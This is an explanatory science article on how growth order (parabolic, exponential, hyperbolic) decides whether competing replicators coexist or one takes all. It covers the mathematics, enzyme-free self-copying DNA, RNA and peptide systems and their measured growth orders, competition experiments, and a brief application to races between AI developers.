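# Hyperbolic and parabolic growth in competition: when one winner takes all and when many survive, from self-copying molecules to AI developers

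## Growth order and the outcome of competition

Evolutionary theorists call anything that causes more copies of itself to appear a replicator. For example, bacteria divide, some molecules act as templates on which copies of themselves assemble, and money left in a savings account earns interest on its interest. A replicator grows at a rate that depends on how much of it already exists. In the textbook pattern, exponential growth, the amount doubles at regular intervals. Some replicators follow slower patterns, of which parabolic growth is the best known, and others follow faster ones, of which hyperbolic growth is the best known.

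How fast replicators grow strongly affects which ones survive competition. In the 1970s, Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, who studied how life might have started from self-copying molecules, noticed that natural selection works differently on replicators that grow faster than exponentially. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski observed slower-than-exponential growth in a test tube, and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry worked out what it implies for selection. Replicators that grow this slowly can all persist together (survival of everybody). Among exponential growers, only the most efficient copier remains (survival of the fittest). Among hyperbolic growers, a replicator with a large enough early share beats a better but rarer rival (survival of the common, which many authors call survival of the first). The usual names for these outcomes go back to Szathmáry. The mathematics does not depend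 on chemistry, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the same equation to AI systems that help build their successors.

### The growth equation

One equation covers all these patterns:

dx/dt = k x^p

Here x is the amount of the replicator, dx/dt is its growth rate, and k is a rate constant that measures how efficiently the replicator copies itself. The exponent p is the growth order, which chemists call the reaction order. In *The monetary growth order*, von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012) applied it to finance and suggested that central banks consider it as a policy instrument. The equation treats the supply of raw material as constant and includes it in k, so it describes growth before raw material runs short.

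Dividing both sides by x^p and integrating from a starting amount x0 gives, for any p other than 1,

x(t) = [x0^(1−p) + (1−p) k t]^(1/(1−p))

For p = 1 the integral is a logarithm and the solution is the familiar exponential. At p = 0, where existing copies contribute nothing to the making of new ones, the amount rises in a straight line. Three other values of p have names of their own:

| Growth order p | Name | Amount at time t | Time to double from x0 |
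|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | parabolic | (√x0 + kt/2)² | 0.83 √x0 / k |
| 1 | exponential | x0 e^(kt) | 0.69 / k |
| 2 | hyperbolic | x0 / (1 − k x0 t) | 0.5 / (k x0) |

A parabolic replicator that starts from almost nothing grows with the square of time, hence the name, and each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. An exponential replicator has a constant doubling time. For a hyperbolic replicator with p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Its doubling times are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, all divided by k x0, so infinitely many doublings take a total time of only 1/(k x0). At that time the formula gives an infinite population, which is called a finite-time singularity. Every p above 1 produces one, at t = x0^(1−p) / ((p−1) k).

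No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must stop describing reality before its singularity. The human population is the classic example. For most of history its doubling time was shrinking, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a "Doomsday" on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead began to slow between 1965 and 1970 (Halley 2026, *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*). Ord, as physicists often do, treats a singularity as a sign that some factor outside the model must take over before that date. He also notes that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time can still fit over a very large range of amounts, because most of the rise comes near the end.

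A quantity can grow faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. Ord's example is dx/dt = x log x, whose solution is a double exponential that grows without limit but stays finite at every finite time. Such laws occupy a narrow range between p = 1 and any p above it. The power-law equation has a singularity even when p is only slightly above 1, but a different formula with very similar growth over the observed range may not.

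### Where the order comes from

The growth order p depends on how copying happens. If every copy can reproduce by itself, twice as many copies yield twice as many offspring, and p is 1. If copying takes two copies acting together, p is 2, because the number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number present. Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators*, write this hyperbolic case as a reaction in which two copies and some raw material yield three copies. The mathematician Vito Volterra argued in 1938 that the basic growth law of a sexual population should not be exponential, because males and females have to find each other. An order of 1/2 arises among template molecules whose new copies stick to the templates and block further copying, an effect called product inhibition.

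The same replicator can show different growth orders in different settings. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, simulated the smallest possible hypercycle (a ring of replicators in which each helps the next one to copy itself), with two kinds of molecule on a grid that had room for one molecule per site. When copying was slow, the numbers climbed hyperbolically until the grid was full. When copying was fast, the molecules stayed in one crowded cluster, and new ones fit only at its edge. The edge of a flat cluster grows with the square root of its area, so growth became parabolic, with an order of 1/2. In three dimensions the order dropped to 2/3. The molecules helped each other in the same way in every run, so a growth order measured under one set of conditions is weak evidence about the order under another.

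### Two rivals growing freely

Suppose two replicators grow side by side without affecting each other at all. Dividing dx/dt by x gives the proportional growth rate of each, k x^(p−1). The logarithm of their ratio then changes at the difference between the two rates:

d/dt ln(x1/x2) = k1 x1^(p−1) − k2 x2^(p−1)

In *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) use the general form of this relation, which holds for any growth law, to determine which of two populations selection favours at a given moment.

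Suppose the two have the same k and differ only in their starting amounts. When p is below 1, the exponent p−1 is negative, so the larger amount has the smaller proportional growth rate and its proportional lead shrinks. When p = 1, the proportional growth rate doesn't depend on the amount, so the lead stays the same. When p is above 1, the larger amount grows proportionally faster, and its lead widens at an increasing pace.

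Suppose two replicators have k = 1 and starting amounts of 1.0 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.25. Under parabolic growth, the amounts at t = 10 are 36.0 and 34.7, and the ratio has fallen to 1.04. The absolute difference has risen from 0.2 to about 1.3, so the smaller replicator catches up in proportion but never overtakes the larger one. Under exponential growth, the ratio stays at 1.25. Under hyperbolic growth with p = 2, the ratio rises to 3.5 at t = 0.9, when the amounts are 10 and 2.86, and to 26 at t = 0.99, when they are 100 and 3.85.

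Even a small departure from p = 1 makes growth depend substantially on size, given enough time and a wide enough range of sizes. In von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry's financial example, continuous interest at 5% a year multiplies any sum by 148 in a century, whether it is one euro or a billion. At p = 0.99, the same rate multiplies one euro by 132 but a billion euros by only 54.

When the rate constants also differ and p is below 1, the ratio x1/x2 tends to (k1/k2)^(1/(1−p)) whatever the starting amounts, as *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) shows. For p = 1, the ratio keeps shifting without limit toward the replicator with the larger k. For p = 2, the replicator with the larger product k x0 reaches its singularity first, so a less efficient copier can win by starting larger. For example, a replicator with k = 1.0 that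 starts at 1.3 becomes infinite at t = 0.77, before one with k = 1.2 that starts at 1.0, which becomes infinite at t = 0.83.

### The time lag and the capability gap

We can measure a leader's advantage by the time lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, or by the ratio of their levels at the same moment. When the level is the capability of an AI system or its developer, this ratio is the capability gap. Under hyperbolic growth, the time lag can stay constant while the ratio grows without limit.

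If the replicators share the same k and p, the follower moves along the leader's curve with a constant delay, equal to the time a replicator needs to grow from the follower's starting amount to the leader's. In the hyperbolic example, the delay is 1/0.8 − 1/1.0 = 0.25. The leader reaches 10 at t = 0.90 and 100 at t = 0.99, while the follower reaches these amounts at t = 1.15 and t = 1.24. The ratio between them still grows, from 1.25 at the start to about 26 at t = 0.99, when the leader is at 100 and the follower is at 3.85, because the curve becomes steeper as the replicators grow.

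The lag is constant for every value of p. It is also constant for parabolic, exponential and double-exponential growth, and for any law in which each replicator's speed depends only on its own current level. Suppose the leader's growth stops abruptly at a ceiling of 100 and the follower later reaches the same ceiling. When the leader stops, at t = 0.99, it is 26 times the follower's size, but the follower catches up 0.25 time units later. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how long it lasts. The important question is what the leader can do in the interval, in particular whether it can stop the follower from reaching the ceiling.

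### A shared limit

So far, no competitor has lost anything except relative standing. In the hyperbolic example, the follower has nearly five times its starting amount at t = 0.99. Competition in the strict sense requires a shared limit, either a common resource or a cap on the total, that makes one competitor's gain another's loss.

Theorists usually picture a flow reactor. Raw material flows into a vessel, the replicators turn it into copies of themselves, and the mixture flows out fast enough to keep the total constant. The outflow removes every kind in proportion to its amount. With the total set to 1, so that x1 and x2 are shares, the equations are

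dx1/dt = k1 x1^p − φ x1
dx2/dt = k2 x2^p − φ x2
φ = k1 x1^p + k2 x2^p

The dilution rate φ is the same for both replicators, so it cancels when one subtracts one proportional growth rate from the other. The log ratio therefore changes at k1 x1^(p−1) − k2 x2^(p−1), as in free growth. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, prove more generally that, for a broad class of growth laws that includes the power law, the shares follow the same paths with or without a fixed total, and only the speed along the path differs. For p = 2 the fixed total also removes the singularity, since a share cannot exceed 1, and Mariano and Fontanari (2024), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, describe the resulting contest as a zero-sum game. With a fixed total, a replicator that loses share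 also declines in number, which need not happen in free growth.

The two replicators can hold steady together only where their proportional growth rates are equal, and that condition gives

x1/x2 = (k1/k2)^(1/(1−p))

For p other than 1 such a balance point always exists. Whether the mixture stays there depends on the sign of p − 1.

When the growth order p is below one, the balance point is stable and the two replicators coexist in a steady state. If replicator 1 has slightly more than its balance-point share, its proportional growth rate falls, because p−1 is negative, and that of replicator 2 rises, so the shares move back. At p = 1/2, the ratio of shares at the balance point is the square of the ratio of rate constants. With rate constants of 1.0 and 1.2, that ratio is 1.44, and the mixture settles at 41% for the slower copier and 59% for the faster from any start in which both are present.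 A tenfold difference in rate constants leads to a hundredfold difference in shares, but the slower replicator still persists. In 1997, Varga and Szathmáry first proved the corresponding result for any number of competitors, which Karev and Koonin also derive.

When p < 1, a rare replicator has an especially strong advantage because its per-copy growth rate, k x^(p−1), rises without bound as x approaches zero. Taken literally, this means that no replicator can go extinct. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) regard that result as an artefact of the simplified equation, and they find definite limits to coexistence when they explicitly model how molecules stick together.

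When the growth order is one, the log ratio changes at the rate k1 − k2, whatever the shares. In the example, this rate is 0.2 per unit of time, so the faster copier takes 46 units to go from 1% of the total to 99%. Starting shares affect how long the contest lasts but not who wins. One competitor drives out the others that depend on the same resource, which ecologists call competitive exclusion.

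The equations leave out chance, which matters when numbers are small. Mariano and Fontanari simulated populations of fixed size in which one randomly chosen replicator may replace another, with odds that favour the better copier. Motoo Kimura's formula from population genetics fitted their results for exponential replicators. By that formula, a single copy of the faster type among 999 of the slower takes over in about one case in six and otherwise dies out while still rare. If it starts with a hundred copies, it is practically certain to take over.

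**When the growth order is above one**, a replicator with slightly more than its balance share grows proportionally faster, which raises its share and speeds it up again. The mixture therefore moves away from the balance point until one replicator takes over. For p = 2 and rate constants of 1.0 and 1.2, the slower copier wins if its share exceeds 1.2/(1.0 + 1.2), or 54.5%; below that, the faster copier wins. With more than two competitors, Bratus and colleagues show that the winner is the one with the largest product of rate constant and starting share.

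An incumbent becomes much harder to displace as its share grows. At p = 2, a newcomer with 1% of the total can displace a rival with the other 99% only if its rate constant is more than 99 times as large. The required ratio grows without limit as the newcomer's starting share approaches zero, which is why Mariano and Fontanari, following earlier theorists, describe the takeover by a hyperbolic replicator as a "once-forever" decision.

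Bratus and colleagues prove that average fitness, the mean copying rate across the whole population, never falls during hyperbolic competition between separate replicators, even when an inferior type takes over. The same is true of exponential competition. In the two-way example, if the slower copier starts at 60%, average fitness rises from 0.55 to 1.0 as that copier takes over, but it would have reached 1.2 had the faster one won. Selection takes the population to the lower of two fitness peaks, and no decline in average fitness shows that the inferior type is winning.

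The importance of starting shares depends on how far p is from 1. With rate constants of 1.0 and 1.2, the slower copier must start with more than 86% of the total to win at p = 1.1, compared with 54.5% at p = 2. At p = 0.9 the two coexist, but the faster one holds 86% of the total. Near p = 1 on either side, then, modest differences in efficiency dominate, and the result looks much like survival of the fittest unless one competitor begins with a very large lead. An estimate that p is above 1 does not alone establish that early leaders are safe. That also depends on how far p is above 1 and on how the leader's margin compares with the differences in rate constants.

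### Separate growth

All of these derivations assume that each replicator's growth depends only on its own amount. Meszéna and Szathmáry show that two parabolic replicators cannot coexist if they stick to each other's copies as readily as to their own. The total x1 + x2 then slows both equally, so the ratio of their per-capita growth rates is fixed at k1/k2. Being rare gives no advantage, and the fitter replicator drives out the other, although each would grow parabolically if it were alone.

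Pooling likewise removes the advantage of being ahead under hyperbolic growth. If every copy of either kind helps both kinds equally, then dx1/dt = k1 x1 (x1 + x2), with the matching equation for replicator 2. The total still grows hyperbolically, but the log ratio ln(x1/x2) changes at the rate (k1 − k2)(x1 + x2), whose sign does not depend on which replicator is ahead. The replicator with the larger rate constant therefore wins from any starting ratio, and if the constants are equal, the ratio never changes.

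Partial sharing falls in between. Suppose each replicator receives all of its own help and a fraction s of its rival's, so that replicator 1 grows at the rate k1 (x1 + s x2). With equal rate constants the lead still widens, but at 1 − s times the speed. With rate constants of 1.0 and 1.2 and a shared limit, the share that the slower copier needs to win rises from 54.5% without sharing to 63.6% when s is one half. Once s reaches five sixths, the slower copier loses however large its lead. Outside chemistry, the counterpart of s is diffusion, the spread of knowledge or technology from a leader to followers through publication, trade, copying or theft. Even partial diffusion can overturn an early lead if the follower makes better use of what it receives.

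Total growth can also be hyperbolic when no individual competitor's growth is. Halley models an epidemic in which each new variant of a virus spreads faster than the one before it. Each variant grows exponentially, but their total grows faster than exponentially and heads toward a singularity until the supply of people to infect runs out. The fitter variants still win, so the newest and rarest keeps overtaking its more numerous ancestors, the reverse of survival of the first. Predicting who survives therefore requires knowing the growth order of each competitor in its own amount, which cannot be determined from a curve fitted to the total.

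An early lead therefore decides a competition permanently only if the growth order is above 1, the competitors share a limit, and each grows mainly from its own amount. If the order is below 1, the competitors settle into a mixture. Without a shared limit, the follower keeps growing and may reach the same ceiling a fixed time later. If growth is pooled, the better copier wins whatever the starting amounts.

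In discussions of AI, a "decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination, and a "multipolar outcome" is a future in which several actors of comparable power persist. Ord argues that AI that speeds up its own development would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all dynamic more likely. Mathematically, the gap does widen for any growth order above 1. Whether the leader becomes a permanent winner also depends on whether it can use its temporary lead to take something the follower needs, and on how much of its progress reaches the follower in the meantime.

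## Self-copying molecules in the laboratory and their measured growth order

Chemists can measure the growth order of a self-copying molecule by mixing different amounts of it with its raw materials and timing how fast new copies appear. These measurements grew out of research on the origin of life. In living cells, enzymes (protein catalysts) separate the two strands of DNA and build a new partner for each, but the earliest replicators must have formed before such enzymes existed. From 1968, the chemist Leslie Orgel and co-workers studied how well a strand of nucleic acid (the family that includes DNA and RNA) can direct its own copying without enzymes. Their template strands, up to 14 units long, lined up single building blocks (nucleotides) and linked them into complementary strands. As Patzke and von Kiedrowski (2007) recount in *Self replicating systems*, templates rich in the smaller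 bases, such as C, worked well, while templates rich in the larger ones, such as G, worked poorly. A good template therefore produced a poor one, and Orgel's group never completed a full cycle of copying.

### The 1986 experiment

Von Kiedrowski (1986), in *A Self-Replicating Hexadeoxynucleotide*, got round this difficulty by starting from ready-made pieces three nucleotides long (trimers) and choosing a sequence that is its own complement. In DNA, C pairs with G, and the two strands of a pair run in opposite directions. The template was the six-nucleotide strand, or hexamer, CCGCGG. Swapping each base for its partner gives GGCGCC, which is CCGCGG read backwards, so a strand that forms on the template is a copy of it. The raw materials were the template's two halves, CCG and CGG. A loose CGG pairs with the CCG half of the template and a loose CCG with the CGG half, which brings the ends of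 the two loose pieces together.

CCG carried a phosphate group on the end that faces CGG, and von Kiedrowski added EDC, a water-soluble reagent that makes the phosphate reactive. A hydroxyl group on CGG then attacks the phosphate, joining the two trimers into one hexamer with the same kind of bond found in natural DNA. Protecting groups kept the outer ends from reacting, although some CCG trimers still linked to each other through their phosphates. The new hexamer and its template then separate, and each can start another cycle.

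Trimers can also join without a template when they collide in solution. Bag and von Kiedrowski (1996), in *Templates, autocatalysis and molecular replication*, write the total rate as

dx/dt = α x^p + b

where x is the template concentration, α x^p is the rate of template-directed copying and b is the rate of spontaneous joining. When copying dominates, the amount of product follows an S-shaped curve: it rises slowly while templates are scarce, then faster, then slowly again as the raw material runs out. In the 1986 reaction, spontaneous joining supplied most of the product and hid the slow start, so the growth curve alone could not reveal p.

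Von Kiedrowski seeded reactions with different amounts of ready-made hexamer and tracked the new hexamer by high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which separates the components of a sample by pumping it through a packed column. The initial rate is the useful one because the trimers are still plentiful and the template concentration is known. A reaction without added hexamer gives b, and subtracting b from the initial rate leaves the template-directed rate. The order p is the slope of the logarithm of this rate plotted against the logarithm of the template concentration. In the 1986 system, the template-directed rate rose with the square root of the template concentration (p = 1/2), so four times as much template only doubled the rate, whereas it would have quadrupled it if p were 1. Chemists call this the square-root law of autocatalysis. A reaction is autocatalytic if its product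 speeds up its own formation.

Later experiments tied the effect to base pairing. Von Kiedrowski's group replaced CCG with trimers of other sequences and again added the hexamer CCGCGG. It sped up the joining of the matching trimer and had a negligible effect on the others, so the added DNA was not acting as a general catalyst. Chemists still use seeding. *Autocatalytic assembly of a chimeric aminoacyl-RNA synthetase ribozyme* reports adding either the finished product or loose fragments, at the same three concentrations, to an RNA enzyme that assembles itself from pieces. It estimates the reaction order from the initial rates with added product.

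### Why the rate follows the square root

The square-root law follows from product inhibition. Let x be the total concentration of template strands, s the concentration of free single strands and d the concentration of pairs. Each pair contains two strands, so

x = s + 2d

Pairs form when two free strands meet, at a rate proportional to s², and they fall apart at a rate proportional to d. When these rates balance,

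d = K s²

where the constant K is larger for strands that stick together more strongly. Together the two equations give x = s + 2K s². If most strands are in pairs, the single s is negligible beside the second term, and

s ≈ √(x / 2K)

Only a free strand can act as a template, because in a pair its partner covers the sites where the trimers would bind. The copying rate is therefore c s, where the constant c includes the supply of trimers, and

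dx/dt ≈ c √(x / 2K)

This is the growth equation with p = 1/2 and k = c/√(2K). Suppose K = 5 in some unit of concentration and 10 strands out of 1,010 are free. Doubling the copying rate takes 20 free strands, which requires a total of 4,020, nearly four times as many.

Meszéna and Szathmáry use the same balance and state the conditions for it: pairing and separation must be fast compared with copying, and the concentration must be high enough for the strands to find one another. Where only some of the strands are in pairs, the order lies between 1/2 and 1. If f is the fraction of strands in pairs, differentiating x = s + 2K s² gives

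p = 1/(1 + f)

Here p is a local order, the percentage by which copying speeds up when the total template rises by 1%. It is 0.50 when 99% of strands are in pairs, 0.67 when half are, 0.80 when a quarter are and 0.91 when a tenth are. The formula also holds when loose trimers occupy some templates, because the number of occupied templates rises in proportion to s.

Growth order therefore depends on both the molecule and its concentration. A molecule that copies itself exponentially when it is rare should slow towards parabolic growth as it accumulates, unless something keeps the strands apart. Sakref and Rivoire (2024), in *Design principles, growth laws, and competition of minimal autocatalysts*, found a compatible result in a model of about the simplest possible replicator, a pair of particles that forms on an existing copy of itself. It can grow exponentially without outside help if the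 rate of spontaneous joining, the strength of binding and the concentrations are all in suitable ranges.

Chemists disagree about which step lowers the order. Paul and Joyce (2004), in *Minimal self-replicating systems*, interpret an order of 0.5 as a sign that the slow separation of a new copy from its template limits the reaction. Sakref and Rivoire distinguish this first separation from the later pairing of finished copies, and hold that slow separation reduces the growth rate but leaves the order unchanged. The derivation above supports their view. If each new copy stayed on its template for a fixed time and never paired again, twice as many templates would still make twice as many copies, so growth would be slower but still exponential. The order falls because free strands pair again, and they do so more often as they become more numerous.

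### Orders measured in later systems

Chemists later built self-copying molecules from altered DNA, from peptides (short chains of amino acids) and from small synthetic compounds. In *A Self-Replicating Peptide Nucleic Acid*, Plöger and von Kiedrowski (2011) used a DNA analogue with a different backbone. Twyman and Clixby (2016) reviewed the synthetic compounds in *Self-Replicating Systems*.

| Self-copying system | Order p | Basis for the figure | Where reported |
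|---|---|---|---|
| DNA hexamer (von Kiedrowski, 1986) | 0.5 | Initial rates with added template, by HPLC | Patzke and von Kiedrowski |
| Four-unit RNA analogue (Zielinski and Orgel, 1987) | 0.5 | Initial rates with added template | Patzke and von Kiedrowski |
| DNA hexamer with a nitrogen-containing joint (von Kiedrowski and colleagues, 1991) | 0.5 | S-shaped growth curve with a parabolic early rise | Bag and von Kiedrowski |
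| Two complementary DNA hexamers that copy each other (Sievers and von Kiedrowski, 1994) | About 0.5 | Kinetic analysis, which showed parabolic growth | Patzke and von Kiedrowski |
| Peptide of 32 amino acids (Lee, Ghadiri and colleagues, 1996) | 0.5; 0.63 at higher starting concentrations | Growth curves, by HPLC | Patzke and von Kiedrowski |
| Synthetic compound (Wang and Sutherland, 1997) | 0.8 | Kinetic analysis | Twyman and Clixby |
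| Synthetic compound (Philp and colleagues, 2001) | 0.9 | Kinetic analysis; added template favoured its own formation | Twyman and Clixby |
| Peptide of 26 amino acids (Issac and Chmielewski, 2002) | 0.91 | Kinetics of joining with a shortened template | Paul and Joyce |
| RNA enzyme that joins its own halves (Paul and Joyce, 2002) | 1.0 | Kinetics of joining with and without template | Paul and Joyce |
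| Peptide with a kink (Li and Chmielewski, 2003) | 0.91 | Kinetics of joining with a distorted template | Paul and Joyce |
| Synthetic compound (Kindermann and colleagues, 2005) | 0.89 | Kinetic analysis | Patzke and von Kiedrowski |
| Peptide nucleic acid hexamer (Plöger and von Kiedrowski, 2011) | 0.5 | HPLC runs with increasing amounts of product, and a fitted kinetic model | Plöger and von Kiedrowski |

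Speeding up the joining step did not raise the growth order. Replacing the hydroxyl group at the joint with a phosphate group made the template-directed reaction of the DNA hexamer about a hundred times as fast, and replacing it with an amino group made it almost ten thousand times as fast. The amino version also copied more selectively, with the ratio of template-directed to spontaneous joining rising from 16 to 430 (in units that suit a square-root law), but its growth was still parabolic. This fits von Kiedrowski's theoretical conclusion that the order depends on how the strands are distributed between the free, paired and trimer-carrying states, not on how hard the joining step is.

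Heating separates pairs, but it also detaches the trimers from the template. Each parabolic DNA replicator copies fastest at a temperature close to the one at which its own pairs melt. Below this optimum the trimers join slowly, and above it too few templates hold both trimers.

Patzke and von Kiedrowski's general condition for exponential growth is that a template must bind its two loose halves more tightly than it binds a finished copy. Normally it binds the copy more tightly, because the copy is a single piece that binds along its whole length, while the two halves must bind separately. Chemists raised the growth order by weakening the binding between finished templates without weakening the binding of the halves too much. The self-copying peptides are spirals that wind round each other, and the early versions, of 32 or 35 amino acids, usually gave an order of 0.5. Issac and Chmielewski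 shortened the template to 26 amino acids, which reduced the oily surface that held the copies together. Li and Chmielewski replaced one amino acid with proline, which put a 30-degree kink in the spiral. The kink had to face away from the contact surface so that it didn't disrupt the binding of the halves.

By the formula above, an order of 0.91 corresponds to about a tenth of the strands being paired, although this figure comes from the simple model and nobody counted the pairs. In principle, the gap between 0.91 and 1 still matters for competition. If the order stayed at 0.91, two replicators with rate constants of 1.0 and 1.2 would settle at shares of about 12% and 88%. With a twofold difference in rate constants, the slower one would keep less than 0.1%, and an experimenter could easily mistake coexistence for extinction.

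### Three escapes from product inhibition

Researchers have also looked for helper molecules and for outside forces to keep the copies apart. Von Kiedrowski's group searched for a "minimal replicase", a small molecule that would speed up joining and stabilize the template while it holds its two halves. They screened a pool of DNA strands with 72 random positions, but the two sequences that came to dominate the pool broke the bond instead of forming it. Outside forces have worked better. Sakref and Rivoire list heat, light, mechanical stress, magnetic fields and simulated tides among those chemists have tried.

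In 1998 Luther, Brandsch and von Kiedrowski attached DNA templates to a solid support so that they could not pair with each other. They let the building blocks bind to the attached strands and joined them with EDC. They then released the finished copies and attached them to free places on the support, where the copies served as templates in the next cycle. They called the method SPREAD, for surface-promoted replication and exponential amplification of DNA analogues. Strazewski (2019), in *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry*, notes that copies otherwise tend to stay paired instead of serving as templates.

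If each template yields y new copies per cycle, the amount grows by a factor of 1 + y per cycle. A hypothetical yield of 80% would give a 357-fold increase in ten cycles. This growth is exponential in the number of cycles, and the experimenter sets the length of each cycle and carries out its steps. Patzke and von Kiedrowski describe SPREAD as the first exponential replication without enzymes, though in a "non-autonomous" system. SPREAD shows that removing the pairing step removes the inhibition, but it does not provide a molecule that grows exponentially on its own.

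Colomb-Delsuc, Mattia and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential self-replication enabled through a fibre elongation/breakage mechanism*, studied small peptide-bearing molecules that link to one another through bonds between sulphur atoms. In solution, the molecules first form rings of three and four. When the experimenters stir the mixture, rings of six appear and stack into long fibres, which grow only at their ends as new rings of six join. Stirring also breaks the fibres, and each break exposes two new ends.

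If the average length of the fibres stays constant, the number of ends is proportional to the total amount of replicator, and growth is exponential. The team tested this. Raising the stirring speed from 200 to 1,500 revolutions per minute cut the average length from 745 to 97 nanometres and made the replicator appear sooner. At a fixed speed, the length stayed essentially constant while rings of six rose from 21% to 75% of the material. To measure the order, the team added ready-made fibres to identical mixtures at 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the material, sampled them every eight minutes and plotted the logarithm of the initial rate against the logarithm of the concentration. The order was 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.166.

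The team acknowledged that this uncertainty allows an order somewhat below 1, so they simulated the proposed mechanism on a computer, which gave an order of 1.000. When they removed breakage from the model, the order fell to about 0.5, for a different reason than in paired DNA. If new fibres start at a steady rate and never break, the number of ends rises in proportion to time and the amount of replicator rises with the square of time, so the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the amount. A measured order of 1/2 therefore does not by itself prove that strands are pairing.

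RNA can act as a catalyst as well as a template. Paul and Joyce's 2002 RNA enzyme, which joins two other RNA strands, could assemble copies of itself from two halves. It bound them in five short, separate stretches, so finished copies separated quickly and the growth order was 1.0. An order of 1 corresponds to exponential growth, but the growth soon stalled because the two halves stuck to each other and the template folded up on itself.

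Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce published a much better system in 2009, which Joyce describes in *Self-sustained Evolution of RNA*, a prize lecture from that year. In this system, an enzyme E joins two pieces of RNA into a second enzyme, E′, and E′ joins two other pieces into E. If E′ appears at the rate c E and E at the rate c′ E′, the pair eventually grows exponentially at the rate √(c c′). The order is 1, even though neither enzyme can multiply without the other, because each copying event requires one enzyme and its raw material. The order is 2 in a hypercycle, where each event requires two replicators.

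Early versions of the pair could barely double their number. After Lincoln and Joyce improved them by repeated selection in the laboratory, they multiplied 100-fold in five hours at a constant 42 °C, with an average doubling time of about 45 minutes. The experimenters could continue the growth indefinitely by repeatedly moving a small part of the mixture to fresh raw material. They had to supply pieces of RNA already nearly half an enzyme long, so the system copies by joining large prepared parts rather than single nucleotides.

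### What competition experiments showed

Competition experiments on these systems are fewer than measurements of their growth order, and they do not test every prediction of the theory.

In 1993 Achilles and von Kiedrowski let the three-unit strand CCG, the two-unit strand CG and the single nucleotide G join in every possible way. The six-unit strand CCGCGG (the hexamer) and its five-unit precursor sped up their own formation and each other's. The main product, the four-unit strand CCGG, sped up only its own formation. All three products needed CCG. When the experimenters added ready-made hexamer, the hexamer and its precursor formed faster, and the output of CCGG fell.

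The added hexamer diverted a shared resource from its rival, which Patzke and von Kiedrowski call a rudimentary form of selection. At any growth order above zero, more template means faster production, and raw material that one product uses up is lost to the others. The advantage of numbers in this experiment is therefore not evidence of survival of the first, which requires an order above 1. The experiment also used a single batch of raw material, so it cannot show whether the four-unit strand would have survived under a continuing supply.

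Selection is clearer in a system that Paul and Joyce classify as a relative of self-copying molecules. In this system, only DNA circles that have already been cut open can cut others. The initial rate rose in direct proportion to the amount of opened DNA, so the order was 1.0. Experimenters then started with circles that had random bases in the parts that recognise a target, and moved a portion of the mixture to fresh circles four times. The molecules that dominated the final mixture had unusually strong base pairing. The measured order and the outcome of selection come from the same chemistry, and both agree with survival of the fittest.

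Lincoln and Joyce ran a larger contest with 12 pairs of their RNA enzymes, each with its own recognition sequences and its own version of the catalytic core. An enzyme occasionally joined a piece meant for one pair to a piece meant for another, producing a recombinant. The 12 pairs could give rise to 132 recombinant pairs. The experiment started with equal amounts of the 12 original pairs and ran for 100 hours. In each of 20 rounds, the population grew 20-fold, and the experimenters then diluted it 20-fold into fresh material. The total amplification was about 10^26-fold, or 86 doublings averaging about 70 minutes each.

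Recombinants absent at the start came to dominate, and three of them made up a third of the final population. The originals' head start did not protect them, as theory predicts for an order of 1. The outcome was less clear-cut than the simplest theory suggests, though, because other types made up the remaining two-thirds. A replicator growing only 10% faster than the rest would gain on them about 400-fold in 86 doublings, so either the leading types grew at very similar rates or something kept renewing the variety.

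According to Joyce, the three winners grew faster than the others in the complex mixture of raw materials and also tended to produce one another through their most frequent joining errors. The competition was therefore partly between groups of types that produced one another, so the theory of separate replicators does not strictly apply. In a later trial with 4,096 possible combinations, the population as a whole still grew exponentially, but it took seven hours to increase tenfold.

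*Competitive exclusion among self-replicating molecules curtails the tendency of chemistry to diversify* (*Nature Chemistry*, 2024) describes an experiment that varied the shared limit directly. It used two systems, each with three kinds of synthetic self-replicating molecule that form through bonds between sulphur atoms. The experimenters repeatedly transferred part of each mixture to a fresh solution of building blocks and then stirred it for four days at 45 °C. In the first system, the replicators depended on the same resources, and the fittest displaced the others. In the second, they divided the resources among themselves, and different replicators coexisted. Coexistence in a test tube is therefore weak evidence of a growth order below 1, because it can also arise when the competitors do not share a limit.

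*Light-driven eco-evolutionary dynamics in a synthetic replicator system* reports two synthetic replicators that bind a helper molecule and, under light, use it to change the oxidation state of the solution around them. When replicators alter their shared environment, their rate constants may shift as they compete, so measurements of each replicator alone need not predict the outcome.

Survival of everybody has much less direct support. When two products that don't copy themselves compete for the same raw material, the ratio of their amounts is k1/k2. For two parabolic replicators, the ratio should be (k1/k2)². A parabolic replicator that copies 1.5 times as efficiently as its rival should therefore end up 2.25 times as common, which an experiment could distinguish from 1.5. Bag and von Kiedrowski wrote in 1996 that this prediction still needed a more elaborate experimental demonstration.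 Much more recently, a reviewer of the theoretical study *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* remarked that an experimental study of parabolic replication was due.

According to Colomb-Delsuc and colleagues, competition can eliminate the weakest replicator only if the order of copying is at least as high as the order of removal. Removal by dilution has an order of 1, so the usual threshold is p = 1. Chemists often infer from the square-root law that parabolic replicators cannot take part in Darwinian selection, but a different kind of removal can shift the threshold. For example, if single strands decay but pairs do not, the loss also follows the square root of the total, and the better copier can drive out the other.

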